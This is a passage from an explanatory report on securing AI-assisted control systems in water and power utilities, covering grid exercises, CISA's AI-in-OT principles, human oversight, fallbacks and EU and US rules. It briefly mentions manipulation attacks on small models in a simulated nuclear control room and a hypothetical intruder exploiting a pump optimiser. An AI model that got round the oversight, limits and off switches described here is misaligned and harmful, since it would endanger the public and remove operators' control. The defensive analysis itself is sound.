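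This last comparison is weak evidence that testing speeds up recovery. Only 16% of respondents had fully integrated plans, so the better group contained at most about 111 organisations and probably fewer. Those organisations may also have more money and spare equipment. A company that rehearses often may become more confident without recovering faster, although a rehearsal could also expose problems and make its estimate less optimistic.

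Actual outages were often longer. In 42% of the survey's ransomware incidents, a facility or system was down for more than a week, and in 11% it was down for one to three months. Hinton also cites research by the backup company Cohesity that found recoveries take about twice as long as companies plan.

Dependence on suppliers may limit both manual fallback and recovery. SANS asked respondents to imagine that their main automation supplier disappeared overnight because of sanctions, bankruptcy or a catastrophic breach. Only 10% said they could operate indefinitely, and 58% said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year. Changing supplier would take one to three years according to 42% of respondents, and three to five according to 28%. Many would therefore have to stop operating before a replacement was ready. An operator that buys a learned controller from another company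 may add a second dependency of this kind.

### GridEx

GridEx is the largest security exercise for North America's electricity industry. The information-sharing centre of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, runs it every two years. In GridEx VIII, more than 370 organisations practised their emergency plans on 18 and 19 November 2025, and executives and officials discussed a simulated crisis the next day, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). Participation grew by 48% from 2023. SecurityWeek attributes this partly to new options that made it easier to take part, so the growth may not reflect greater concern.

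The GridEx VIII scenario combined cyberattacks with physical ones. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that it included a sporting event, drones and military threats. This combination strains an operator because the same few people may have to judge whether a substation is safe to enter, whether its readings are genuine and which customers to reconnect first.

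NERC published its lessons in March 2026. Two of its recommendations, which ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces, concern coordination:

- Defence sites in the United States and Canada should work with the power industry on a common picture of events during a crisis and a shared understanding of how reliable the sites' power needs to be.
- Reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across whole regions, should improve communication with the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which power company executives work with the government.

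Communication had also been a problem two years earlier, in the GridEx VII exercise. More than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations took part, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. In the discussion for executives, simulated cyberattacks made it harder for power companies to use their established communication channels. Simulated physical and digital attacks, also coordinated, then hit substations in Texas and Louisiana and threatened important natural gas hubs. Daily Energy Insider reports that the exercise showed industry and government needed to communicate better.

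Similar advice after two exercises may mean that the industry had not fixed the problem. It may also result from the exercises' design, since bringing hundreds of organisations together and disrupting their usual channels is likely to cause communication problems. Participants know the date in advance, so GridEx cannot measure how long they would take to notice a real attack. It is better at finding missing telephone numbers, conflicting plans and people who each thought someone else would make a decision.

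These recommendations concern gaps between organisations. A power company that put its guards and cybersecurity staff under one chief would still have to communicate with the nearby defence site.

### The argument over merging

Supporters of merging physical and digital security point to warnings and duties that separate departments miss. Security Management's *Strengthening Infrastructure Security* describes an American energy company that connected its physical security systems to its IT and personnel records. The system can automatically withdraw employees' access when they leave. Power companies have 24 hours to do this for people with access to critical sites, and guards cannot meet that deadline if nobody tells them about a dismissal. The article also claims faster detection and lower costs but provides no figures, and its author works for AlertEnterprise.

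The example supports linking records more than merging departments. The personnel office did not have to join the security department for the guards to receive its updates. With linked records, however, an intruder who marks the field staff as dismissed might lock them out of a substation during an emergency. The operator would need another way to let them in, such as a key in a sealed box.

Critics of merging digital and physical security worry about losing expertise. A chief from IT may have a PLC patched before anyone has tested the patch, or spend the guards' budget on software. A chief from physical security may have the opposite bias. Respondents to the 2019 ASIS study named differences in culture and skills as the biggest barrier to merging, which supports the critics' premise that the jobs are different. It does not show that merging loses expertise, because a single department can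 still employ specialists.

Many critics think that coordination is enough, and the 2025 SANS survey partly supports them. Christopher reports that organisations that could see at least part of an attack's path from the office to the equipment mostly had separate teams that coordinated and shared their logs. The 13% that could see the whole path almost always had a security operations centre in which IT and OT shared detection tools. People in both groups shared information, whether or not they reported to the same manager.

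The survey also provides some evidence for involving field staff. Organisations that felt fully prepared for future attacks were 66% more likely to include field technicians in their exercises, though the same report elsewhere gives the figure as seven times as likely. Only 14% of the 330 respondents, or about 46, rated themselves fully prepared. Such self-ratings can change abruptly. In Fortinet's surveys, the share that put their organisation at the highest level of OT security fell from 49% to 17% in one year. Springer interprets this as greater honesty, which would mean that many of the earlier ratings were too high.

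No published study appears to compare similar operators that did and did not merge their digital and physical security departments under one chief. Researchers could stage the same door alarm and suspicious login at several matched utilities, before and after some of them merged, and time how long staff took to connect the two events. They would also need a group that shared alarms between separate departments, to tell whether any improvement came from the merger or from sharing alarms.

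Until someone does this, operators have better grounds for sharing alarms and rehearsing with field staff than for changing who reports to whom. Both are also easier to reverse than merging departments. A merger may still make sense where departments refuse to share information, as long as an engineer who understands the process can block security measures that would endanger it.

The argument matters much less in a utility like the one in Cavendish, where two people run both water and wastewater. They have no departments to merge, and they already share everything they know about the pumps. But they need someone outside the utility to call when a strange login appears overnight, and someone to relieve them if they have to run the pumps by hand for several days.

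## What official guidance asks of operators, suppliers and AI developers

A utility with two staff has no committee to judge AI products, but suppliers may still offer them or build them into equipment the utility already buys. Government agencies have written advice for operators in this position. The fullest is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, issued it on 3 December 2025. BP and several companies that sell security products, including Fortinet and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it. The guidance is not binding, although some operators have separate legal duties.

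### The four principles

| Principle | What operators should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how models fail, train staff and keep up manual skills | Staff may misread a model's output or forget how to run the process without it |
| Consider whether AI suits the job | Compare it with simpler equipment, protect data and question suppliers | AI adds complexity and may give attackers a new way in |
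| Establish governance | Assign roles, test away from live equipment and carry out audits | After an incident, people may disagree about who was responsible |
| Build in oversight and failsafes | Keep logs, involve people in critical decisions and plan for the AI to fail | Adding AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail |

The comparison with simpler equipment could save an operator the most trouble. NSA (2025) summarises the advice as adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Suppose the pumping station spends $40,000 a year on electricity. An AI optimiser would save $4,000 by pumping when electricity is cheap, but an ordinary timer would save $3,000. The AI therefore adds only $1,000 in savings, which has to outweigh the licence fee, the staff time and the risk of a new connection.

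CISA gives a fictional example of such an assessment, in which an operator wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and requires false alarms to be rare. The only risk in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. A model that misses a failure could do more harm, especially if staff have cut back their own inspections because they trust its predictions.

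### Sending data out of the control network

When an AI model in a supplier's cloud needs data from the plant, CISA prefers that a computer inside the control network push the data out, so that the AI never has standing access. Giving the supplier a permanent connection into the network would be easiest, but an intruder who broke into the supplier's systems could use it too. The pumping station could instead send its water level and flow to an outside server every few minutes.

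Like a one-way gateway, this suits a model that only informs staff, such as the read-only maintenance model that CISA uses to illustrate good monitoring. CISA gives much less detail about how a model that chooses set points should send them to the PLC. Staff could enter them by hand, or the model could run on a computer inside the control network.

The outside model could instead leave its number in a staging area. A computer in the control network would collect the number, check that it is between 4 and 4.5 metres, and pass it to the PLC. An intruder who controlled the model could then hold the stop level at 4 metres, leaving the town with 200 cubic metres less water in reserve, but could not overflow the tank this way.

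Outgoing data needs protection too. CISA warns that an attacker could use a central store of plant data to plan more precise damage, and that network diagrams and control logic stay valuable for years. Readings that an operator would normally discard quickly may also survive inside a model trained on them. Operators should find out where the supplier keeps the data, who can see it, and whether a foreign government could order the supplier to act against the operator's interests.

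### Human involvement and fallback

CISA tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person takes part in the decision. It warns that a bad command can endanger people and that a model may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. Limiting such control still allows controllers like the one in Yokkaichi, which sets valves by itself within fixed rules.

Where a model changes control logic by itself, CISA suggests creating points at which a person has to step in. The trigger could be a limit on the model's output or a second sensor that gives a different reading from the first. At the pumping station, the optimiser might set stop levels freely until the water level implied by the flow meters differed from the sensor's reading. The PLC would then reject the optimiser's changes until someone had checked the tank.

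CISA also wants operators to be able to return every AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the model's output must be before they switch. For example, the PLC could go back to its old set points of 3 and 4.5 metres if the optimiser's number is late, missing or outside the range. The plant's safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

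*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that keeping services running should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. The group had held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, notes that the group cited the SANS figure of 15% for sustained manual operation. Returning to simple automation is much easier than running by hand, because a station that loses only its optimiser still has a working PLC. Many more operators should therefore be able to meet CISA's demand, provided they kept the old program and still know how to use it.

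### Language models and safety decisions

In the firmest wording in the principles, CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Under this advice, a language model could still summarise maintenance records or draft a work order, but it should not decide whether staff can bypass the float switch during a repair.

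Many decisions are harder to classify, because whether a model's decision is a safety decision depends partly on the equipment around the model. At a station with no float switch and no limit in the PLC, any stop level could flood the road. With both protections in place, choosing between 4 and 4.5 metres mainly affects the electricity bill and the reserve of water. An operator who removes a limit may therefore turn an acceptable use of AI into one that CISA advises against, without changing the model.

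Language models have improved since December 2025, so their tendency to invent facts may become a weaker reason for the advice. The risk of manipulation remains a strong reason, as the attacks on small models in the simulated nuclear control room suggest, and simple devices such as float switches don't have this weakness.

On 30 April 2026, agencies from five of the seven countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, separate advice on language-model agents. NSA (2026) describes it as a guide to the risks of agents in critical infrastructure, including defence. According to TechInformed, the guide groups these risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural and accountability risks. At the pumping station, a privilege risk might be an agent that writes maintenance reports but also has permission to change set points. An accountability risk might be a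 log that records a new set point but not whether a person or an agent entered it. The December principles already recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, which would remedy the second problem.

### Terms for the supplier's contract

Some control equipment now comes with built-in AI, so an operator can acquire a model without deciding to. The AI may also need an internet connection. CISA recommends that operators address these issues when they negotiate the contract. The list below applies CISA's main recommended terms to the pump optimiser.

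- **Disclosure of AI features.** The supplier explains which functions use a model and what the model can change.
- **Software components and hosting.** The supplier lists the software in the product, a document known as a software bill of materials, and says where the model runs.
- **Warnings about bad output.** If the supplier finds signs that the optimiser can recommend a dangerous stop level, it tells the utility, even if no attacker is involved.
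- **Use of data.** The contract says whether the supplier may train other models on the utility's readings, and where it stores them.
- **Working offline.** The utility asks whether the optimiser can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier.
- **Switching AI off.** The utility decides when to disable the AI features, and the rest of the product keeps working.

The last term matters most during an emergency. Without that term, an operator who distrusts the model might have to either leave it on or switch off the whole control system.

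The warning about bad output fills a gap in ordinary security practice. Suppliers often have a procedure for announcing software flaws, but a model can produce harmful recommendations even when its software is working as designed. If ten water companies use the same optimiser, a warning after one receives a bad recommendation could protect the other nine.

CISA's list does not include a right to delay or refuse an update, which an operator would need in order to test new versions. It also does not set a deadline for warnings or specify who pays for damage. Lee adds that operators should ask AI suppliers for warranties and commitments to continue the service. A commitment from a bankrupt supplier may be worth little, so a copy of the model that runs on site would be better protection.

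Weak bargaining power is a bigger problem. A large power company can probably insist on these terms, but a town that buys one optimiser may have to accept the supplier's standard contract or go without. Going without is reasonable if a timer would achieve most of the saving.

### The 2024 Homeland Security framework

The December principles are addressed mainly to operators and affect AI developers through operators' contracts. An earlier document from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the November 2024 *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, addresses each party directly. It sets out voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, operators, civil society and government. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes some of these responsibilities.

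| Party | Duties in the 2024 framework | What the December 2025 principles add or change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Check the hardware and software they buy, manage vulnerabilities, test systems and encrypt data | Document their security duties for AI services |
| AI developers | Test for bias, failures and vulnerabilities, and support independent assessment of models that pose heightened risks | Disclose AI features and warn of bad output, if the contract requires it |
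| Operators | Maintain strong cybersecurity around AI and tell the public how they use it | Limit active control, keep a fallback and question suppliers |

DHS covered three kinds of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI, and failures in AI's design or use. Its approach helps small operators because a developer who follows it tests the optimiser for every customer, including those who don't know what to ask. The December principles are more useful to an engineer because they describe connections, limits and fallback in control systems.

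DHS intended to keep updating the framework, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), a notice from the water industry's information-sharing centre. Less than four months after publishing the framework, DHS abolished the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which it had consulted on it. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which took effect on 7 March 2025, also ended CIPAC, a council through which government and infrastructure companies had worked together.

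DHS does not appear to have withdrawn or revised the framework since then, so it seems to remain available as advice, though without the board that helped write it. In 2026, Jennifer Ewbank, a former senior CIA official, called the framework and the December principles a meaningful foundation in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, but she wanted mandatory requirements to follow. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that a replacement for CIPAC arrived on 30 June 2026, but no body appears to have taken over the AI board's work on the framework.

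NIST, another part of the government, has started similar work. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that would cover both IT and OT. This was an early step, so operators could not yet use the profile to judge a product.

### What zero trust changes

In a traditional design, a firewall keeps strangers out of the control network, and the equipment inside accepts commands from any computer that can reach it. Under zero trust, each person and device has to show that it should have access, and the operator plans as if an intruder were already inside. On 29 April 2026, CISA and four other US departments and agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which advises on how to do this in industrial networks. They wrote it mainly for federal agencies, but any operator can use it.

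The guide never mentions AI, but much of it applies to the pump optimiser. Most OT networks have no authentication, so an old PLC cannot check who sent a command. CISA therefore recommends placing the checks around the equipment. A supplier's engineer would connect through a jump host, a single guarded computer that requires a second proof of identity and can record the session. The connection would work only during an agreed maintenance period. On PLCs that support it, the utility could let the optimiser change only the stop level.

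CISA also recommends a formal review before any change to the control system. Engineers check that the change is feasible, others consider its effects on safety, operation and maintenance, and a manager approves it. Staff make a full backup immediately before and after the change. The process is familiar in industry but poorly suited to AI products that change often. If a supplier retrained the optimiser every week, the utility would face 52 reviews a year. The utility could ask for four updates a year instead, or agree in advance on tests that routine updates must pass.

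CISA insists in the guide on emergency access, so that access controls don't lock staff out of the equipment when a password is lost or a login server fails. It also advises operators to name in advance the people who may disconnect systems during an attack, and to review these plans at least quarterly and test them once a year. Each section of the network should be able to keep its critical functions running without the others.

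When the sender is a model, zero trust can confirm that a stop level of 5.1 metres came from the authorised optimiser, but not that 5.1 metres is sensible. Signed sensor readings have the same weakness, because a stuck sensor's false readings will still carry valid signatures. The utility therefore still needs the float switch and the limit in the PLC.

### A utility buys a pump optimiser

Suppose a water utility with five pumping stations buys an optimiser that chooses each tank's stop level every hour. The agencies do not assign duties to particular jobs, so the table shows one reasonable way to apply their advice at this utility.

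| Duty | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The general manager decides, after the control engineer, control-room staff and cybersecurity manager have reviewed the plan | The same people review any request to give the optimiser more authority | No, though comparing AI with a timer is an extra step |
| Set limits | The control engineer chooses a range of 4 to 4.5 metres and programs it into each PLC | Only the control engineer can change the range | Partly. Staff used to choose one stop level and now choose a range |
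| Test updates | The supplier runs the optimiser on past data, then staff use it for advice only | The control engineer repeats the tests before accepting a new version | Partly. A retrained model can behave differently even if its program is the same |
| Watch for drift | The control engineer records how accurately the optimiser predicts demand | Control-room staff compare predicted and actual demand each week | Yes |
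| Disconnect | The supplier agrees to an off switch that works without its help | Anyone on shift in the control room can use the switch without asking | Partly. Staff could already stop a pump, but not a model |
| Report an incident | The contract states what the supplier must report and how quickly | Control-room staff tell the general manager, who tells the supplier and the authorities | Partly. Bad advice from a model now counts as an incident |

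Watching for drift is the only duty with no equivalent at a station with fixed set points. Suppose the optimiser's demand forecasts are normally wrong by 5%, and the error rises to 12% after a new housing estate opens. If the control engineer has set a threshold of 10% over a week, the stations return to fixed set points until the supplier has retrained the model. Judging whether 12% is unusual requires a record from before the purchase.

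Someone other than the supplier should also test its updates. CISA recommends starting with simple tests, then using realistic equipment that is not in service, before any trial on the live system. A utility without a test system could use the new version only for advice at one station while the old version keeps running at the other four.

The people on shift should be able to disconnect the optimiser because they are the first to see a problem. Running without it uses a little more electricity, but waiting to reach the general manager could do much more harm. Restoring it can wait for the control engineer. The utility should also decide in advance what counts as an incident. For example, three out-of-range numbers in a night might warrant a call to the supplier even if the PLC rejected all of them.

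CISA's list of the key people in AI governance includes senior leaders, cybersecurity teams, and experts in OT, IT and AI, but no physical security staff. If the optimiser runs on a computer in a roadside cabinet, whoever manages the cabinet's keys should take part in the review. CISA does better in the zero-trust guide, which treats badges and checkpoints as part of containing an attack.

### Operators who cannot see their networks

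Much of this advice assumes that operators can tell what their equipment and networks are doing. Lee doubts that many can, and wants them to install OT monitoring before AI adoption goes further. His company, Dragos, which sells such monitoring, reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring probably helps, but it may not account for the whole difference, because well-monitored companies are also likely to have more staff and better backups. Ransomware is also much easier to notice than a model that slowly becomes less accurate.

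Sources with less to gain support Lee's premise. CISA says in its zero-trust guide that OT logging is often minimal. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the water systems attackers hit in 2026, much of the affected equipment was not separated from the rest of the network. Federal agencies are better funded, but *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that government auditors found they had not taken OT security steps that were already mandatory.

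The objection is strongest for monitoring the whole network, which needs special tools and people who can interpret their alerts. Monitoring the optimiser costs much less. A station that makes one decision an hour makes 8,760 a year, and a spreadsheet could hold the time, readings and chosen stop level for each. If the utility keeps its own copy, an investigator could later tell whether a bad stop level came from a bad reading or from the model. These records would not reveal an intruder elsewhere in the network.

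CISA partly answers the objection by telling operators to consider, before they buy an AI system, whether they have the capacity to maintain it, but it sets no minimum. A reasonable minimum would be that an operator who can't keep this record, or has nobody to read it, should not let a model change set points. Fixed limits, a float switch and an off switch don't depend on monitoring, so they would still protect such an operator from AI that came built into other equipment.

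### When human approval fails

The other weakness is that the principles list better safety and reliability among the benefits of human involvement but include no measurement of how often people catch a model's mistakes. CISA acknowledges that staff can rely on AI too much, overlook problems it misses and lose the skills to work without it. False alarms from a model can also distract them.

Suppose control-room staff at one station must approve all 8,760 stop levels recommended each year. At 30 seconds each, that takes 73 hours. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, staff see about nine bad ones a year, and after months of approving correct numbers, they may stop looking closely. If they catch two out of three, three bad stop levels still get through each year, and the limit in the PLC has to stop them. The limit would block any stop level above 4.5 metres even without the 73 hours of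 review.

CISA also advises operators to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks the pump at each of the five stations once a day and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks, or about 18 times a year. If each pump has a real fault once every two years and the model catches them all, it also raises two or three real alarms a year, so about seven out of eight alarms are false. Staff would have good reason to start ignoring the alarms, but they would then ignore the real ones too.

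Approval can also be too slow, which operators can foresee by calculating how long each process would take to cause harm. It can fail, too, when many requests arrive at once, as it did for Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco.

Given these problems, people are likely to do better making a few important decisions, with enough time and information, than approving every routine action. Such decisions include whether to widen the optimiser's range, accept a new version or restart it after a fault. CISA's wording allows this approach, because it emphasises critical decisions and suggests fixed limits where a model acts by itself.

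An operator can also test how well its staff catch dangerous recommendations. The control engineer could mix a few into the ordinary ones on a training screen and count how many the staff reject. If they approve a stop level of 5.1 metres because the screen recommended it, the utility discovers the problem in training, where the mistake can't flood a road.

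## Laws that divide the duties, and whether regulation has worked

Utilities are not legally required to follow any of CISA's advice on AI. Binding rules go into less detail about how to run an AI controller, but they determine who must report an outage and who can be fined. The European Union has the most detailed rules for AI in infrastructure, though most of them do not apply yet. In the United States, duties depend mainly on the sector. A power company faces audits and large fines for weak cybersecurity, while a water utility has few binding duties.

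### One utility under three EU laws

If the utility with five pumping stations and a pump optimiser is in an EU country, three laws may apply to it at the same time.

| Law | Subject | What the utility has to do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Cybersecurity | Manage risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents | National laws were due by 17 October 2024 |
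| Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive | Sabotage, natural hazards and other threats that are not digital | Assess risks, protect its sites, plan for recovery and report incidents | Ten months after the government tells the utility that it is critical |
| AI Act | AI used as a safety component, among other uses | Follow the supplier's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight and keep logs | 2 December 2027 |

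NIS2 and the CER Directive require EU governments to write the duties into national law, and many were late. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully written NIS2 into national law.

NIS2 generally covers organisations with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both turnover and assets. It also covers a smaller utility if the government names it a critical entity under the CER Directive. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to choose these entities and another month to notify them. A utility notified in August 2026 must meet its CER duties from June 2027.

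Under NIS2, the board must approve and oversee the cybersecurity measures, and its members can be liable for failures. For critical entities, national law must set the maximum fine to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The CER Directive excludes whatever NIS2 already covers, and NIS2 covers the physical surroundings of computers as well as the computers themselves. The lock on a roadside cabinet containing a PLC therefore falls under NIS2, while the fence around a water tank falls under the CER Directive. A utility can reuse one risk assessment for both, which would be sensible because the same intruder might breach both.

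### When the AI Act counts a controller as high-risk

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This category does not include factories, so it would not cover a controller like the one at the chemical plant in Yokkaichi.

The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its introduction gives as examples systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The pump optimiser, which exists to save electricity, is harder to classify. Whether a bad number from it endangers anyone depends on the PLC's limit and the float switch, so a lawyer classifying the software would have to ask an engineer about both.

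The introduction also states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. A model that monitors network traffic for intruders is therefore outside the high-risk rules, even at a large power station. A product that also monitors water pressure would not be exempt, because cybersecurity would not be its only purpose. The exemption spares operators a heavy approval process for defensive tools. But some of these tools can also block commands, and if one wrongly blocks the command that stops the pump, the tank can overflow just as it would with a bad controller.

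The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses whose rules now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU product safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

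Once the rules apply, the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, has most of the duties. It has to manage the system's risks, document how the system works, build in logging and human oversight, and protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data. For infrastructure, the supplier checks its own compliance, without an outside body. It also registers the system with a national authority instead of in the EU's database, most of which is public, so outsiders will still struggle to find out which utilities let AI run equipment.

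An operator can accidentally take on the supplier's duties by changing the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If the utility removed the float switches and relied on the optimiser to prevent overflows, it would probably become the provider under the law and have to meet the provider's documentation requirements.

Many existing systems may never come under the high-risk rules. The 2024 text exempts systems already on the market at the start date unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private water company that buys an optimiser in 2026 might therefore run it for years without the rules applying to it.

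### Duties on the makers of equipment

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to manufacturers of products with software and a data connection, including most modern PLCs. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report both flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to sell products with secure default settings, list each product's software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

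Secure default settings would address one weakness seen in the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, where some of the PLCs still had their factory passwords. But the improvement will be slow, because the design rules apply only to products sold after the start date and OT equipment often stays in service for 15 years. A PLC installed in November 2027 could still be running under the old rules in 2042.

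Some of the CRA's requirements overlap with the contract terms CISA recommends. An EU utility will not have to negotiate for security updates or for warnings about exploited flaws in products the CRA covers. It will still need a contract term for cases where a model gives bad advice without having been attacked, because the CRA's reporting duty concerns security. A cloud service the utility buys separately may also fall outside the CRA, unless a product needs it to work.

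The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and is the closest of these laws to traditional functional safety. Manufacturers must design control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and machines must keep evidence of software changes. An outside body must assess the design of some safety components that keep learning, which is stricter than the AI Act's self-assessment for infrastructure. The regulation also puts cybersecurity into a law that safety engineers already have to read.

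### Reporting a compromised optimiser

The EU rules are easiest to compare through a single hypothetical incident on Monday 6 March 2028, when all of them should apply. The water utility is a critical entity, and its optimiser, which the authorities classify as high-risk, starts and stops pumps directly. Overnight, an intruder uses an unknown flaw in the optimiser's software to keep the pumps off. By 06:00 the tanks are empty, 40,000 people have no water, and staff realise that something is badly wrong. They switch the optimiser off. At 10:00 they call the supplier, who finds that the intruder exploited its software. Supply is normal again by evening.

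| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March, 06:00 | Utility, under NIS2 | National incident response team or cybersecurity authority | Early warning, including whether an attack seems likely |
| Tuesday 7 March, 10:00 | Supplier, under the CRA | Incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning of the exploited flaw |
| Thursday 9 March, 06:00 | Utility, under NIS2 | Same as before | First assessment of severity and effects |
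| Thursday 9 March, 10:00 | Supplier, under the CRA | Same as before | Nature of the flaw and what users can do |
| 14 days after a fix is available | Supplier, under the CRA | Same as before | Final report on the flaw |
| About 9 April | Utility, under NIS2 | Same as before | Final report on the cause and the remedy |

The reporting deadline runs from when an organisation becomes aware of the incident. NIS2 also covers technical failures that severely disrupt a service, so the utility doesn't have to establish that somebody attacked it. Staff who mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, as Braham's staff did at first, would still have to send an early warning if the outage was serious enough.

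The AI Act may add no duty to report an AI failure that leaves a town without water for a day. Suppliers must report a disruption of critical infrastructure to the market surveillance authority, the product regulator responsible for AI, within two days if it is "serious and irreversible". An outage that ends by evening is probably reversible. If the outage seriously injured someone, the supplier would have up to 15 days to report it, or 10 days if someone died, and the utility would have to inform the supplier and the authority immediately.

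Whether the utility reports directly to the physical security (CER) authority depends on how the intruder got in. If the attack came over the internet, the cybersecurity authority passes the information on. If the intruder cut through a fence and plugged a laptop into a cabinet, the utility may also owe the CER authority a first report within 24 hours and a detailed one within a month. Staff might not know at first which of these happened, so they would do best to tell both authorities.

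If the attack had happened in early December 2026, only the NIS2 and CRA reports would have been due. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report. This would spare the utility some repeated data entry, but its staff would still have to work out which laws apply while they are trying to refill the tanks.

American companies raised similar problems at a workshop in June 2024. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants from government, industry and research wanted to know what counts as an AI incident, which incidents to report and whether the existing cybersecurity channels would be adequate. One participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass among themselves. Microsoft helped pay for the workshop, and a single meeting cannot establish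 how common the confusion is. The EU rules only partly resolve it, because they specify which organisations must report but leave each company to decide which executive is responsible for doing so.

### Electricity and water in the United States

Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory in 2005, two years after the blackout that began in Ohio. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which have applied since 2008, cover both digital and physical security. The water sector has no equivalent set of mandatory standards.

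| | Electricity | Drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| Main federal duty | Meet the CIP standards | Assess risks and prepare an emergency plan every five years |
| Digital security | Control access, monitor systems, manage patches and prepare for recovery | Consider computers and automation in the assessment |
| Physical security | Restrict access to important control systems and protect the most critical substations | Consider physical barriers in the assessment |
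| Checks | Regular audits, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day | Utilities certify that they have done the work, and the EPA inspects some of them |
| Mostly exempt | Local distribution networks | Systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer |

The CIP standards show how binding rules can allow for the way OT works. Companies have to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. If a patch applies to their equipment, they must install it within another 35 days or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. A company that cannot shut down a substation to install a patch can therefore comply by isolating the affected equipment. NERC wrote the physical security standard for critical substations in response to the rifle attack at Metcalf.

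The standards apply to equipment according to its effect on the grid, whether or not it contains AI. They mainly cover computers whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. They would clearly cover a learned controller that opens breakers, but might not cover one that plans tomorrow's generation, although a bad plan could also cause trouble. If the same test applied to water systems, it would not cover an optimiser that set the tank's stop level too high, because the tank takes 30 minutes to overflow.

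In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to use its existing powers to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems. It told states to include the cybersecurity of OT in their periodic inspections, called sanitary surveys. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new obligation through a memorandum, without the required formal process or legal authority. A federal appeals court suspended the policy that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, counts this dispute among the legal, political and funding obstacles that have repeatedly slowed stronger requirements.

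The court never made a final ruling on whether the policy was lawful. The episode therefore shows that the EPA's legal basis for it was weak, but not that water utilities were unable to comply.

### National incident reporting in the United States

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which would give several sectors a common reporting duty, but the act still has no final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November.

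The rule would give operators 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until it takes effect, CISA encourages them to report voluntarily.

Under the 2024 proposal, water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer would mostly be exempt. Braham, with 1,700 residents, would not have had to report the attack on its pump, even though other towns learned from cases like this that their own malfunctions might be attacks. The final rule could draw the line elsewhere, but many commenters asked CISA for a narrower scope and less work.

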